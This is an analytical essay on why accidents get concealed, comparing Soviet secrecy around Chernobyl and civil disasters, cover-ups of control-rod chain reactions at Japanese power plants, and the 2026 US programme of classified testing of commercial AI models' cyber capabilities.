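The KGB, the Soviet security service, had already hidden an accident at Chernobyl from the public. In September 1982 a fuel channel in the first unit broke and fuel entered the surrounding graphite. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Unsealed Soviet Archives Reveal Cover-ups at Chernobyl Plant Before Disaster* (2021), documents released by Ukraine's security service show that radiation escaped and that the KGB took measures "to prevent panic and provocative rumors". This explains why the neighbours did not know about the accident. The station's managers did know, but the Ministry of Power investigated it so badly that it never established the cause.

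The government announced the 1986 explosion two days after it happened, but officials then applied formal secrecy much more widely. On 27 June the health ministry's Third Main Directorate, which cared for nuclear weapons workers, ordered staff to classify information about the accident, the results of patients' treatment, and the radiation injuries of clean-up workers. The record of the Politburo's July meeting was top secret and existed in a single copy. A Russian historian published excerpts from it in 2000.

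This secrecy affected people who still had to make decisions about their health. Shcherbina admitted to the Politburo that officials had not informed the population properly about radiation and that people had not known how to behave. Yet the authorities were studying the effects closely. Savranskaya describes a report in which Ukraine's health minister told his superiors in Moscow that doctors had checked children's thyroids at least two or three times in 1986. As at Hanford, the government measured a hazard and discussed it more openly with its own experts than with the public, although the Soviet authorities did at least examine and treat people.

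Some of this secrecy lasted almost until the end of the Soviet Union. In November 1988 the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov complained to Gorbachev that somebody was obstructing publication of an engineer's book about the Chernobyl accident. Sakharov thought it absurd that foreigners should know more about the accident than Soviet citizens did. Yaroshinskaya (2011) recalls in *Chernobyl's Dirty Secrets* that the Communist Party at first refused to let members of the Soviet parliament see the leadership's secret records of the accident. She gained access to the most sensitive ones in 1991.

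Ukraine has since opened many of its own files. The Wilson Center's *28 Newly Translated Documents on Chernobyl, 1973-1991* (2019) contains Ukrainian KGB records that became public in 2016. Moscow did not do the same for the fortieth anniversary in 2026. The New Daily (2026) reports that only a few Russian government agencies can see the KGB files there, so it uses the records of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which had been in contact with the KGB about the disaster. Those records may reveal more about Soviet misinformation after the explosion than about why a reactor designer failed to follow up a letter in 1984.

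### Why the warnings failed

Classification, the designers' reputation, rivalry between ministries and fear of punishment could each have kept a warning from the operators. The evidence for each of these causes varies with the piece of information withheld.

| Information | Who did not receive it | What the documents establish |
|---|---|---|
| The causes of the 1975 Leningrad accident | Chernobyl's staff | The organisations running the stations did not share it, and the official explanation was misleading |
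| The danger of the rods, found in 1983 | Control-room crews | NIKIET wrote to the stations, but nobody changed the rules or explained the danger to the crews |
| The 1982 radiation release at Chernobyl | The public | The KGB suppressed the news to prevent panic and rumours |
| The danger of the rods, in August 1986 | Foreign experts | Soviet leaders and scientists knew about it and the delegation left it out |
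| The Politburo's discussion of the causes, and medical data | The public | Officials classified them |

Formal classification clearly explains some of the secrecy after the accident, but it is a much weaker explanation for what the operators didn't know beforehand. Shteynberg's commission cited no secrecy order covering the Leningrad findings, and NIKIET could hardly have written to every RBMK station about the rods if the stations had been barred from knowing about the subject. An order about Leningrad may still exist in Moscow's archives. Even without one, people who had spent their careers in a weapons ministry may have shared information reluctantly out of habit.

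The division between the ministries is better documented. INSAG-7 directly blames poor communication between the organisations running the stations for the Chernobyl staff not knowing about the Leningrad accident, and at the July meeting each ministry readily blamed the other. But this is stronger evidence that the ministries were separate than that they were rivals. Nobody has produced a document showing that a Sredmash official withheld the findings because the Ministry of Power was a competitor.

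The omission in Vienna was most likely meant to protect the reactor's reputation. Shcherbina had told the Politburo that inspectors would reject the RBMK, and he also spoke of regaining the Soviet nuclear industry's reputation. The same motive could also explain the story of the badly made fuel channel at Leningrad, but that is only an inference.

Fear of punishment has the least evidence as an explanation for why operators were not told about the faults. After the 1982 accident, the Ministry of Power removed Chernobyl's chief engineer and reprimanded Bryukhanov, and the staff's pay depended partly on how much electricity the station produced. Managers therefore had reasons to play down trouble, which could have made them less willing to report their own accidents, but this does not explain why they did not receive warnings from other people.

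The weapons programme may have done more harm through its engineering habits than through its secrecy rules. In 1990 A. K. Kalugin, whom the commission described as a representative of the reactor's scientific managers, wrote that years of running military reactors without accidents had convinced Soviet engineers that correct instructions were enough to guarantee safety. Designers who believed this could set a limit on the number of rods instead of fixing a dangerous fault. They also had less reason to explain the limit, because they expected the operators to obey it anyway.

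## Soviet civil disasters and general censorship

Soviet organisations other than Sredmash also kept accidents quiet. Censors restricted news of train crashes and crushes at football grounds, even though an enemy could have learned nothing about bombs from it. If military secrecy were the whole explanation, such news should have come out promptly. The censorship of civil disasters is the strongest evidence for the regime explanation, and it suggests that the Soviet press would have said little about a serious nuclear accident even at a plant with no weapons connection.

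### The list of forbidden subjects

The Soviet government set up its censorship office, Glavlit, in June 1922. Under a statute reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Last Published Statute on Censorship*, Glavlit had to work with other government bodies on lists of state secrets that nobody could publish. According to *The materiality of secrets* (Siddiqi, 2023), these lists grew from a few pages in the 1930s to 183 pages in 1987. The lists were also secret, so people who had never seen them often assumed that the rules forbade more than they did.

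Leonid Vladimirov, a science journalist who defected to Britain in 1966, recalled the list in *'Glavlit'* (Vladimirov, 1972) as a thick volume marked "Secret" that editors kept in a safe and nicknamed the Talmud. According to him, nobody could publish information about "earthquakes, avalanches, landslides and other natural disasters" on Soviet territory, or about "fires, explosions, aeroplane, naval and mine disasters, rail accidents", without special government permission. Newspapers could report such events freely if they happened outside the communist bloc. The section on farming forbade specific reports of losses from drought, floods or cattle disease. Vladimirov does not mention human epidemics.

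He was writing from memory about the 1950s and early 1960s, but Siddiqi, who had access to later archival research, also lists news of accidents and disasters among the restricted subjects.

The list had a section on military information, but it put the rules on disasters under "General Information", along with rules against reporting food shortages, price increases and rising Western living standards. Reports on most of these subjects would have been of little military use to an enemy, but any of them could have made readers think less of their government.

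Vladimirov also found the military censors efficient and surprisingly liberal, though Glavlit had the final say on publication. The atomic censors were much stricter. They had to approve any mention of atomic energy, military or peaceful, even in science fiction, and some articles waited five months for approval. A report of a nuclear accident therefore had to get past both the general ban on disasters and a specialist censor.

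Glavlit's staff read each newspaper before printing and again before release, and a printer who printed copies without approval could go to prison for up to eight years. Officials could keep an ordinary rail crash out of the papers without a special order, though they did issue special orders to classify information about Chernobyl in 1986.

### The crush at Luzhniki

On 20 October 1982, Spartak Moscow played the Dutch club Haarlem at the Lenin Stadium in Moscow's Luzhniki district. As the crowd left, a crush on a stairway killed 66 people, many of them teenagers. The next day a Moscow evening paper printed a short notice, quoted in Sportstar's *On This Day*, saying that an accident had taken place, that "there were casualties" and that an investigation was under way. Two national sports papers then described the match in detail without mentioning the deaths. Soviet citizens who wanted to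 know more had to listen to foreign radio stations.

The disclosure delay was therefore one day for the accident and six years and nine months for the number of dead. In July 1989 the newspaper Sovetsky Sport reported that as many as 340 fans had died and that the authorities had covered it up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World : Soviet Soccer Tragedy Told*. Later that month the government daily Izvestia quoted an investigator from the Moscow prosecutor's office who corrected the toll to 66 dead and 61 injured and denied that police had pushed anyone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The death toll in a 1982 soccer...* (1989).

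Sovetsky Sport's journalists had not seen the investigation's files, and the paper admitted in September that it could not confirm its figure. The investigator said his office had never hidden anything, because any researcher could have asked for the files. That defence is weak because the press had not told people there was a major disaster to ask about.

The 1982 notice left out the number even though there was no weapons secret to protect, and nobody has shown who was responsible. Glavlit's list would have justified the omission, but a cautious editor or city official could have left the number out without consulting a censor.

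It is harder to measure how long air crashes stayed hidden. Vladimirov's list covered both military and civil crashes, but a rule doesn't show how long any particular crash was kept secret. In August 1979 two airliners belonging to Aeroflot, the state airline, collided over Ukraine and killed 178 people, including players from the Tashkent football club Pakhtakor. The club was a focus of Uzbek pride, according to the University of Oxford's *The Pakhtakor-79 Monument (Uzbekistan/Ukraine)*, and its supporters would almost certainly have noticed that the players were gone. This collision is therefore a poor guide to crashes that killed only people unknown to the public, which the authorities could have hidden more easily.

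### Harrison's case that secrecy protected the party

The economic historian Mark Harrison makes the fullest argument that the Soviet political system produced this secrecy. His *Secret Leviathan* (2023) describes four supports for it: state ownership of nearly everything, comprehensive censorship, a code of silence that the Bolsheviks learned as an underground party, and secret police who supervised a "secret department" in every state workplace.

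The first support is close to the ownership explanation. When the state owns the railway, the stadium and the newspaper, an accident is government business from the start. State and cooperative enterprises accounted for about a third of the Soviet economy in 1924 and, officially, 99 percent by 1937. But Harrison argues that a monopoly does not determine how its owner will use it. In his view, the party's code of silence freed its members from feeling they owed the public an explanation for their decisions.

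Harrison argues that secrecy lets rulers decide without pressure from interested groups and prevents outsiders from judging the results. It also gives rulers a reason to vet officials, which helps them exclude people they consider disloyal. However, each secret slows government work and leaves more officials ignorant of things they need to know. Harrison thinks a little secrecy makes a state more capable, but that beyond a certain point it makes the state weaker. A ruler who cares most about staying in power will accept that loss. In an otherwise favorable review of *Secret Leviathan*, the economist Anders Åslund (2023) doubts that a little secrecy makes a state more capable. He points out that the Nordic countries have been extremely open since the eighteenth century and have very capable governments.

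Harrison's evidence for the scale of the secrecy comes mostly from archives. Between 1930 and 1941 the central government and its main economic committee issued 32,415 decrees but published only 3,990, or about one in eight. More than 5,000 were top secret. He also searched a digital collection of Russian books for "Glavlit", the name of the censorship office. At its peak in the 1920s the name appeared about once in every 400,000 words. From 1931 until the late 1980s the censors kept it almost entirely out of books.

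Harrison (2017), in *Secrecy and State Capacity*, estimated the burden of secrecy by sorting 1,003 management files that the KGB in Soviet Lithuania kept between 1954 and 1982. About 34 percent were about tracking secret papers, around ten times his estimate for the United States in 2010. Each inventory of secret documents was itself secret, so officials had to record it in another inventory. Harrison warns that the surviving files may not show how officers spent their time, and that a secret police force may not be typical of Soviet offices.

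A 1947 law provided a natural experiment by introducing severe penalties for officials who revealed secrets through carelessness. The existence of each labour camp was a secret, so camp commandants could no longer legally order food, arrange rail deliveries or use the bank. They wrote anxious letters to their superiors, who set up committees that never solved the problem. Work slowed until people found ways round the rules.

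Ministries also hid information from each other. In 1948 the interior ministry refused to tell the finance ministry how many prisoners and guards the national budget had to pay for. Soviet officials were withholding information from colleagues who needed it long before the first RBMK, which makes the failure to warn Chernobyl's operators look less peculiar to the nuclear industry.

The Soviet government also concealed its defence spending. For 1980 it claimed to have spent 17.1 billion rubles, or under 3 percent of national output. The CIA estimated 94 billion, or 15 percent. When Gorbachev decided to publish the true figure, his officials could not calculate it, because artificially low weapon prices and hidden subsidies had concealed the real cost from the leadership as well.

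None of these figures is a count of accidents. They are better evidence that secrecy was extensive and expensive than that it was meant to protect the party, because a government that sincerely feared invasion might also have paid these costs.

### The argument from military mobilisation

Dmitry Fomin, an economist in Novosibirsk, makes that objection at length in *The myth of Leviathan* (Fomin, 2024), arguing that Soviet secrecy rose and fell with the danger of war. In a total war, a country's factories, harvests, railways and population all contribute to its military strength, so much civil information is useful to an enemy. Britain and Germany also stopped publishing economic statistics during the Second World War. On this view, the Soviet Union was unusual mainly because it stayed mobilised for so long.

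Fomin points out that the government published plenty of statistics in the 1920s, when a habit of secrecy left over from the revolutionary underground should have been strongest. Defence spending then rose from 2.3 percent of national output in 1930 to 8.2 percent in 1932, after Japan invaded Manchuria, and the last pre-war statistical yearbook covered 1935. The yearbooks resumed in 1957, the year the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile. He also quotes Glavlit's head in the late 1930s, who complained that the press had let through 2,428 top-secret items in two years, including the locations of 195 garrisons. Siddiqi agrees that military and security concerns drove much of Glavlit's work.

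The timing fits less neatly than Fomin suggests. According to Harrison, Glavlit had closed most of the gaps in its censorship by about 1930, before Japan invaded Manchuria. Secrecy about the defence budget changed in the opposite direction from what Fomin's theory predicts. The government began falsifying the budget in 1930 to help its diplomats at disarmament talks, then resumed publishing true figures in 1936, when war was closer. The return of the yearbooks in 1957 also fits Harrison's explanation, since Stalin had died four years earlier and his successors were relaxing many controls. Fomin has also changed his dates. His 2024 article ends the open period in 1931, while *The history of secrecy in the context of wars* (Fomin, 2026) extends it to the mid-1930s.

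Fomin also defends Soviet secrecy, and this affects his judgment. He says there was nothing secret about the political killings of the 1930s because newspapers covered the trials. In fact, the police executed hundreds of thousands of people without a public trial.

Fomin's argument works best for industrial accidents. From a report of an explosion at a chemical works, a foreign intelligence service could learn where the works was and how much production it had lost. A report of a crush on a stadium stairway would reveal nothing of that kind. Fomin could reply that news of the crush might cause unrest, since he counts internal stability among the purposes of military secrecy. But protecting stability in this way also protects the people in power, so this version of his theory predicts the same behaviour as Harrison's. Harrison makes a similar concession. Fomin quotes him as writing that the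 communist leaders did not distinguish between the survival of the country and the security of their regime. If so, it may be pointless to ask which of the two motivated their secrecy.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The effects of general censorship and military secrecy are easiest to separate in the late 1980s, when Gorbachev loosened censorship. If general censorship alone had hidden both military and civil disasters, both should have come out at about the same time. If military secrecy had an effect of its own, the military disasters should have stayed hidden longer.

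| What the government hid | Type | When the secret began | First official account | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the defence budget | Military | Late 1950s or early 1960s | May 1989 | About 30 years |
| The Mayak explosion | Military | September 1957 | June 1989 | Almost 32 years |
| Number of dead at Luzhniki | Civil | October 1982 | July 1989 | 6 years 9 months |

The delays in the last column are much longer for military secrets mostly because those secrets began earlier. All three secrets ended within about three months of one another, which favours the regime explanation. This is weak evidence, because there are only three secrets and the announcements did not tell the whole truth. Western experts still thought the new defence figure, 77.3 billion rubles, was far too low.

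Military secrecy also seems to have had some effect of its own. In November 1986 the party leadership agreed in principle to publish defence spending, but opposition from the planning agency, the KGB and others delayed publication for two and a half years. Carnegie Endowment (2011) notes that many of the revelations of the Gorbachev years were not entirely new, and that truly secret documents began to appear only after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. However, those documents came from the party as well as the armed forces, so it is not clear that military secrecy explains their later release.

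A better test would start with every serious accident now known from the archives, including the obscure ones. For each, a historian would record how long it stayed secret after 1987, when open discussion of censorship resumed. Counting the years before then would mostly measure how old the accidents were. The comparison would also have to match accidents by the number of dead and witnesses. Thousands of people saw or heard about the crush at Luzhniki, while most witnesses to an accident in a closed city had sworn to keep the city's secrets.

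## Accidents hidden by Japanese power companies

Hokuriku Electric and Tokyo Electric (TEPCO) hid two uncontrolled chain reactions, one of them for 28 years. Both were investor-owned companies in a democracy with a free press, and Japan had no nuclear weapons programme. Some of TEPCO's reactors had a distant military connection through their designer, General Electric, which had once run Hanford, but this did not bring them under any secrecy law. Concealment therefore does not require dictatorship, state ownership or military secrecy.

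### The chain reaction at Shika

At 2.18 a.m. on 18 June 1999, Hokuriku's Shika 1 reactor was out of service for a periodic inspection, according to Ishikawa Prefecture's record of the accident. Staff were preparing to test an improved shutdown system. In a paper for a Kyoto University seminar, Keiji Kobayashi (2007), a critic of the industry, reconstructed what happened next from the company's and the regulator's reports.

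Shika 1 was a boiling-water reactor, in which water pressure pushes the control rods up into the core. A latch on each rod catches in grooves about 15 centimetres apart, so a rod that slips should not fall further than that. To test one rod, the staff began closing the valves that supplied water to the other 88. The line that normally carried surplus water back to the reactor was shut, so pressure built up behind the valves still open. The pressure lifted some rods slightly, which freed their latches, and then held the latches open. When workers closed the valve on the side that pushed a rod in, the pressure on the other side drove the rod out.

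Three rods slid about 60, 120 and 150 centimetres out of the 3.7-metre-tall core, and a chain reaction began. An alarm should have warned of the high pressure, but staff had switched it off for an earlier test. The reactor's instruments detected the chain reaction and triggered an emergency shutdown, which failed because the closed valves blocked the water that would have pushed the rods back in. The shift supervisor had to tell workers to reopen the valves by hand. The chain reaction lasted about 15 minutes, with the lids of both the reactor vessel and its containment off.

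Nobody was hurt and no radioactivity escaped. World Nuclear News' *Shika 1 criticality rated at INES 2* describes the company's two reconstructions of the power surge. The reactor reached 2 percent of full power in one and briefly reached 15 percent in the other, because the neutrons released immediately by fission could sustain the reaction alone. In the second case, the fuel's heat would then have slowed the reaction before the fuel was damaged. Both reconstructions are estimates because the instruments went off scale, leaving a gap of about eight minutes in the readings.

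### How the plant hid it

The plant manager and 13 colleagues met that night in the emergency response room. According to Kobayashi, many of them recognised that something serious had happened. But Hokuriku was due to start building a second reactor at Shika two months later, and four days earlier staff had found a crack in one of the first reactor's emergency diesel generators. The manager feared that news of the accident would delay the new reactor and the restart of the first, so he decided to hide it. The plant's chief reactor engineer, whose job included checking such decisions, was at the meeting and did not stop him.

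The plant then told head office by video link that electrical noise had produced a false signal and that the power had not risen. Managers gave the shift supervisors the same story and told them to leave the event out of the logbook. Somebody wrote "inspection" on the chart that had recorded the surge and cut the alarms out of a printout. Three days later the staff ran the test with a revised procedure. There is no sign that anyone investigated the cause of the surge in detail.

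The plant asked an engineer from Hitachi to analyse the event, and he and his superior concluded that there had been a chain reaction. According to Japan Press Weekly (2007), the plant asked him not to tell anybody.

In November 2006, after a scandal over data from hydroelectric dams, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) ordered all the power companies to search their records for past misconduct. Hokuriku sent its technical staff a questionnaire, and one employee described the accident. The company announced it on 15 March 2007, seven years and nine months after it happened. NISA ordered the company to shut down the reactor for checks the same day. In *Shika-1 Uncontrolled Criticality Incident Cover-up*, Philip White of the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), an anti-nuclear group, called for the company to lose its licence.

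### TEPCO's cracks and the man who reported them

TEPCO, the country's largest power company, had already been caught falsifying records. The public learned in August 2002 that the company had hidden or misreported signs of damage found during inspections in the 1980s and 1990s. Investigators examined 29 suspect cases, most involving cracks in the shroud, a stainless steel cylinder around the reactor core. According to TEPCO's own report in September 2002, staff at one reactor found cracks in September 1996 but told the government they had found them in November, and staff at another reported only the cracks that ran almost all the way round the shroud.

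The 29 cases varied in seriousness. The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002) reported NISA's preliminary view that 14 involved only technical disagreements between TEPCO and General Electric, whose subsidiary had carried out the inspections. Five involved neglect or falsified results, four involved a poor attitude to safety, and the other six involved possible breaches of technical requirements.

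An employee of the subsidiary had told the industry ministry about the falsified records in July 2000. Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal* cites a source saying the ministry did not contact General Electric about his allegations until November 2001. CNIC's *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups* notes that TEPCO set up a joint investigation with the subsidiary only in May 2002. Officials thus knew of the allegations for two years before the public did. NISA also revealed the informant's name, a serious breach of trust in an industry where inspectors depend on power companies for work.

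Several senior TEPCO executives resigned. That autumn, officials planned to suspend one reactor for a year over a faked airtightness test, according to the press report *Tepco reactor faces one-year suspension*. They considered the faked test worse than hiding the cracks because the company had deceived government inspectors during an official inspection.

### The accident of 1978

The November 2006 order also revealed much older cases. Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants* reported that in January 2007 TEPCO admitted falsifying technical data nearly 200 times between 1977 and 2002, but was likely to escape punishment because the three-year time limit had passed. In March TEPCO disclosed that a chain reaction had probably occurred at Fukushima Daiichi's third reactor on 2 November 1978. Five of the 137 control rods had slipped out during an inspection, and the reaction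 may have lasted seven and a half hours.

According to Japan Press Weekly, the night operator noticed an abnormally high neutron reading at about 3 a.m. but did not imagine that rods had come out. A deputy leader on the next shift discovered the problem at about 8 a.m. Staff then altered the records. The only surviving document was a handwritten page kept by an employee of Toshiba, the reactor's builder. Kobayashi complains that TEPCO refused to publish the analysis behind its conclusion. Unlike Hokuriku, TEPCO received no shutdown order, partly because there was so little evidence. Destroying records may have protected the company from punishment even after it confessed.

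By the end of March 2007, the power companies had reported 97 cases of irregularity or concealment at nuclear stations. Kobayashi counts ten in which control rods had slipped out, seven of them at TEPCO. At Fukushima Daiichi's fourth reactor, 34 rods slipped at once in 1998, though each moved only about 15 centimetres and no chain reaction followed. TEPCO changed its procedure at another station after a slip there in 1993, but did not tell its other stations or Hokuriku. World Nuclear News' *Reactions to Shika 1 criticality* reports that the industry ministry and Japan's Atomic Energy Commission said sharing such experience could have prevented the Shika accident.

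This resembles the failure to tell Chernobyl's staff about the Leningrad accident, but no weapons ministry was involved in Japan. The Japanese case therefore weakens the argument that Sredmash's military habits are needed to explain the Soviet silence. NISA thought following the correct procedures would prevent more slips, but Kobayashi wanted equipment that would physically stop workers from closing the valves in the wrong order.

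### What the companies wanted to avoid

The most immediate motive was to avoid the cost of keeping a reactor shut. TEPCO's internal investigation found that employees felt a "strong sense of responsibility" to keep the stations running and not to prolong inspections, according to Nuclear Engineering International. They came to believe they did not have to report a problem unless it affected safety. Japanese practice at the time generally required a company to repair or replace a cracked part, even if the reactor could have run safely with it. Reporting a harmless crack could therefore mean a long and expensive shutdown.

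The staff were sometimes right that a fault posed little danger. The Japan Times' *Agency admits errors in reactor inspections* (2003) reported that NISA had concluded a cracked shroud at another company's reactor would remain safe for five years even if the cracks grew. But the companies were judging their own faults in secret, and had good financial reasons to judge them minor. The article also reported that NISA had seen streaks in a 2001 inspection and failed to recognise them as cracks, so the regulator could not be relied on to notice faults that a company left out.

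Fear of public reaction was the second motive. Opponents of nuclear power in Japan had influence. In 2006 a court ruled that Hokuriku should shut down its second reactor at Shika because of the earthquake risk, though the company kept operating it while it appealed. After the TEPCO scandal, the prefectures of Niigata and Fukushima withdrew their consent to using plutonium fuel, according to CNIC's *Nuke Info Tokyo No. 92* (2002). Under the regime explanation, this kind of pressure should force companies to disclose accidents, and in the long run it may. At Shika it had the opposite effect. The manager, who had more reason than a Soviet plant manager to worry that the neighbours would block construction, hid the accident partly to avoid trouble over the new reactor.

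The power companies' close relationship with their regulator, NISA, made concealment easier. NISA belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. A plan to separate the two appeared in 2002, but NISA was still part of the ministry in 2007.

### Silence without a secrecy law

The law required the company to report the accident at Shika, as American rules require of civil operators, and concealing it was a crime. Any of the 14 people at the meeting could have told the regulator without breaking a secrecy law, whereas disclosing classified information is illegal. The managers relied instead on loyalty, altered records and lies to colleagues. They gave head office and the shift supervisors a false explanation, which restricted knowledge of the accident much like compartmentalisation does, but without security clearances.

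These methods were less secure than classification because the companies could not control every copy of the evidence. A Shika employee had kept a copy of the alarm printout. TEPCO's copies of some inspection documents had been destroyed a year after the inspections, but General Electric kept its own and gave them to the ministry. A weapons plant worker who kept such papers at home or gave them to an outsider could have gone to prison. Once NISA demanded the truth in 2006, the employee who answered Hokuriku's questionnaire was helping the company obey the law, while a Mayak worker who disclosed the same kind of information would have been breaking it.

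Even so, nobody spoke up about Shika for almost eight years. Fear for their company and their jobs can evidently keep a group of employees silent without the threat of prison. After 2002, the employees involved also knew that the regulator had exposed an informant.

### How often national secrecy appears elsewhere

The motives at Shika also exist in other industries and countries. *Causes of Risk Information Concealment* (Chernov and Sornette, 2016) compares disasters in industry, finance, government and the armed forces. Dmitry Chernov became interested in concealment while training managers at RusHydro, a Russian hydroelectric company. One manager told him that headquarters used the company's security service to check reports from its power stations, because station managers preferred to send reassuring news.

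Chernov and the risk researcher Didier Sornette studied 25 disasters in detail and about 20 others briefly, and identified 30 causes of concealment. The full text, reprinted in Chernov (2015), *Causes of Failures in Intra- and Inter-organizational Risk Information Transmission*, lists the disasters in which they found each cause.

| Cause of concealment | Disasters listed |
|---|---|
| Short-term financial and management targets | Most |
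| A culture of "success at any price" and "no bad news" | Most |
| Close ties between officials and industry | 10 |
| Constant pressure to hurry | 9 |
| Fear of prosecution | 5 |
| Fear of public panic | 4 |
| National security secrecy | 4 |

The four entries for national security secrecy are Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle, the Soviet army's unreadiness for the German invasion of 1941, and the influenza and SARS epidemics, which count as one. This cause therefore ranks near the bottom, though a few others, such as high staff turnover, have only three entries. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 appears under close ties with officials and fear of panic, but not under national security secrecy.

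This ranking can't show that national secrecy is a weak cause where it applies. Chernov and Sornette chose well-known disasters, and they acknowledge that this could bias their picture of how organisations behave. Many of their cases, including the collapses of Enron and Barings Bank, had no military side, and none of the disasters they examine at length happened at a nuclear weapons plant. They also define concealment broadly enough to include facts that didn't reach the right people because of complexity or miscommunication. Their study is better evidence that commercial pressure and fear of superiors are enough to make people hide serious risks in many industries.

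They go too far in suggesting that the world might never have learned of the falsified Japanese records without the 2011 earthquake, since many had already become public in 2002 and 2007. They also blame national arrogance, arguing that Japanese engineers trusted their country's technology and work ethic too much to take small defects seriously. That may have contributed, but the manager at Shika had simpler reasons for hiding the accident there.

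### Comparing the delays

The Japanese cases show that accidents can stay hidden for years, or even decades, without being classified. They also show that private ownership and elections do not reliably prevent concealment.

| What stayed hidden | Type of plant | Disclosure delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction at Shika 1, 1999 | Civil | 7 years 9 months |
| TEPCO's earliest hidden cracks, late 1980s | Civil | About 13 to 15 years |
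| Probable chain reaction at Fukushima Daiichi, 1978 | Civil | 28 years 4 months |
| Oldest incident on the Savannah River list, 1957 | Weapons | 31 years |
| Explosion at Mayak, 1957 | Weapons | Almost 32 years |
| Green Run at Hanford, 1949 | Weapons | About 36 years |

The delays at the weapons plants are longer, but six cases are too few to show how much of the difference is due to secrecy law. The chain reactions of 1978 and 1999 became public within a week of each other because of the same government order, so their delays differ mostly because one happened much earlier. The same is true of the Soviet secrets that ended in 1989.

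The accidents also differed in scale. No radioactive material escaped from Shika, so there was no contaminated milk or sick farm animals to alert the neighbours, and the people who most needed to know were operators of similar reactors. The releases hidden at Hanford and Mayak spread over large areas. A private company without a secrecy law would have found such releases much harder to hide, because anyone with a radiation counter could have measured the fallout and published the results.

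## Classified testing of commercial AI models in the United States

The managers at Shika and TEPCO hid their accidents without a secrecy law. In 2026 the United States government began classifying its tests of whether commercial artificial intelligence (AI) systems can find and exploit faults in other people's software. Private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build and sell the most capable systems, known as frontier models, some of which can do this.

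Secrecy law has bound private firms in a democracy before, including Hanford's contractors, but the government owned Hanford and used it to make bomb material. AI companies own their models, sell them to the public, and did not inherit them from a weapons programme. Classified testing of these models shows that a government can impose secrecy because of what a technology can do, whatever its origins. It does not by itself show a hidden accident, because nobody has produced evidence that the tests revealed a disaster that officials concealed.

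### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from general release because it was good at finding unknown software flaws. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up two things.

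The first was a "classified benchmarking process", a set of secret tests of a model's ability to carry out and defend against cyberattacks. Officials also had to choose a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, the agency that intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right under the order to see how its model scored.

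The second was a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". These partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, may get a model before the public does, so the government's access can start more than 30 days before public release. Accounts of the order often describe the period simply as 30 days before release. Trump wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

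The classified tests cover only cyber capabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as whether a model acts on human values, towards protecting AI and computer networks from attack. It adds that the system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or 30 days is too short to find the dangers.

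### A framework that is secret without being classified

The framework was due by 1 August. Two days later a White House official told Axios that it "was complete by the deadline" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026), but the White House would not describe its contents. The administration then decided not to publish it. Axios reported that only participating companies would receive the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026), which left other developers, researchers and allied governments unsure what it contained.

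Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, writes that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Publishing the general rules would therefore break no secrecy law, and the White House needs another reason to withhold them from people outside the process. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

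Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference that "we want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He did not name the companies involved or confirm that any of them had handed over an unreleased model. The White House had told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This exclusion means that the tests cover only part of the market, though the government can hardly preview a model privately once its developer has published it.

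### Voluntary review and rejected models

Critics doubt that the arrangement is voluntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* bases its argument mainly on events in June and July. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to both. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in July.

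The think tank firmly opposes the administration but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its argument about pressure is persuasive, because a company that has just seen the government take a competitor's product off the market has good reason to agree to a request. But these interventions were public. OpenAI announced the limited release itself, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". The export controls also temporarily cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos, so the agency was evidently not directing everything.

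In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slowed them, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He did not name the models or explain what was wrong with them, and he may have been counting the public cases from June.

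If there were others, outsiders can't tell whether the government stopped a dangerous product, misjudged a safe one, or treated one company more harshly than its competitors. VandeHei thought the government's involvement looked like "smart, proactive thinking". The same report could support either his approval or the critics' alarm, because the facts needed to judge between them are missing.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

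In August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, used the Freedom of Information Act to request the framework, the names of the participating companies, and the legal authority for the review. On 1 September it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House offices for cybersecurity and science. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that takes effect before a full trial. Protect Democracy supports rigorous testing of frontier models but argues that the executive branch is choosing which products companies can release, without a law from Congress or any outside check (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

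The two sides reached an agreement in September. In October the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office, refused to release any of 30 records. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the office had withheld key documents despite the agreement.

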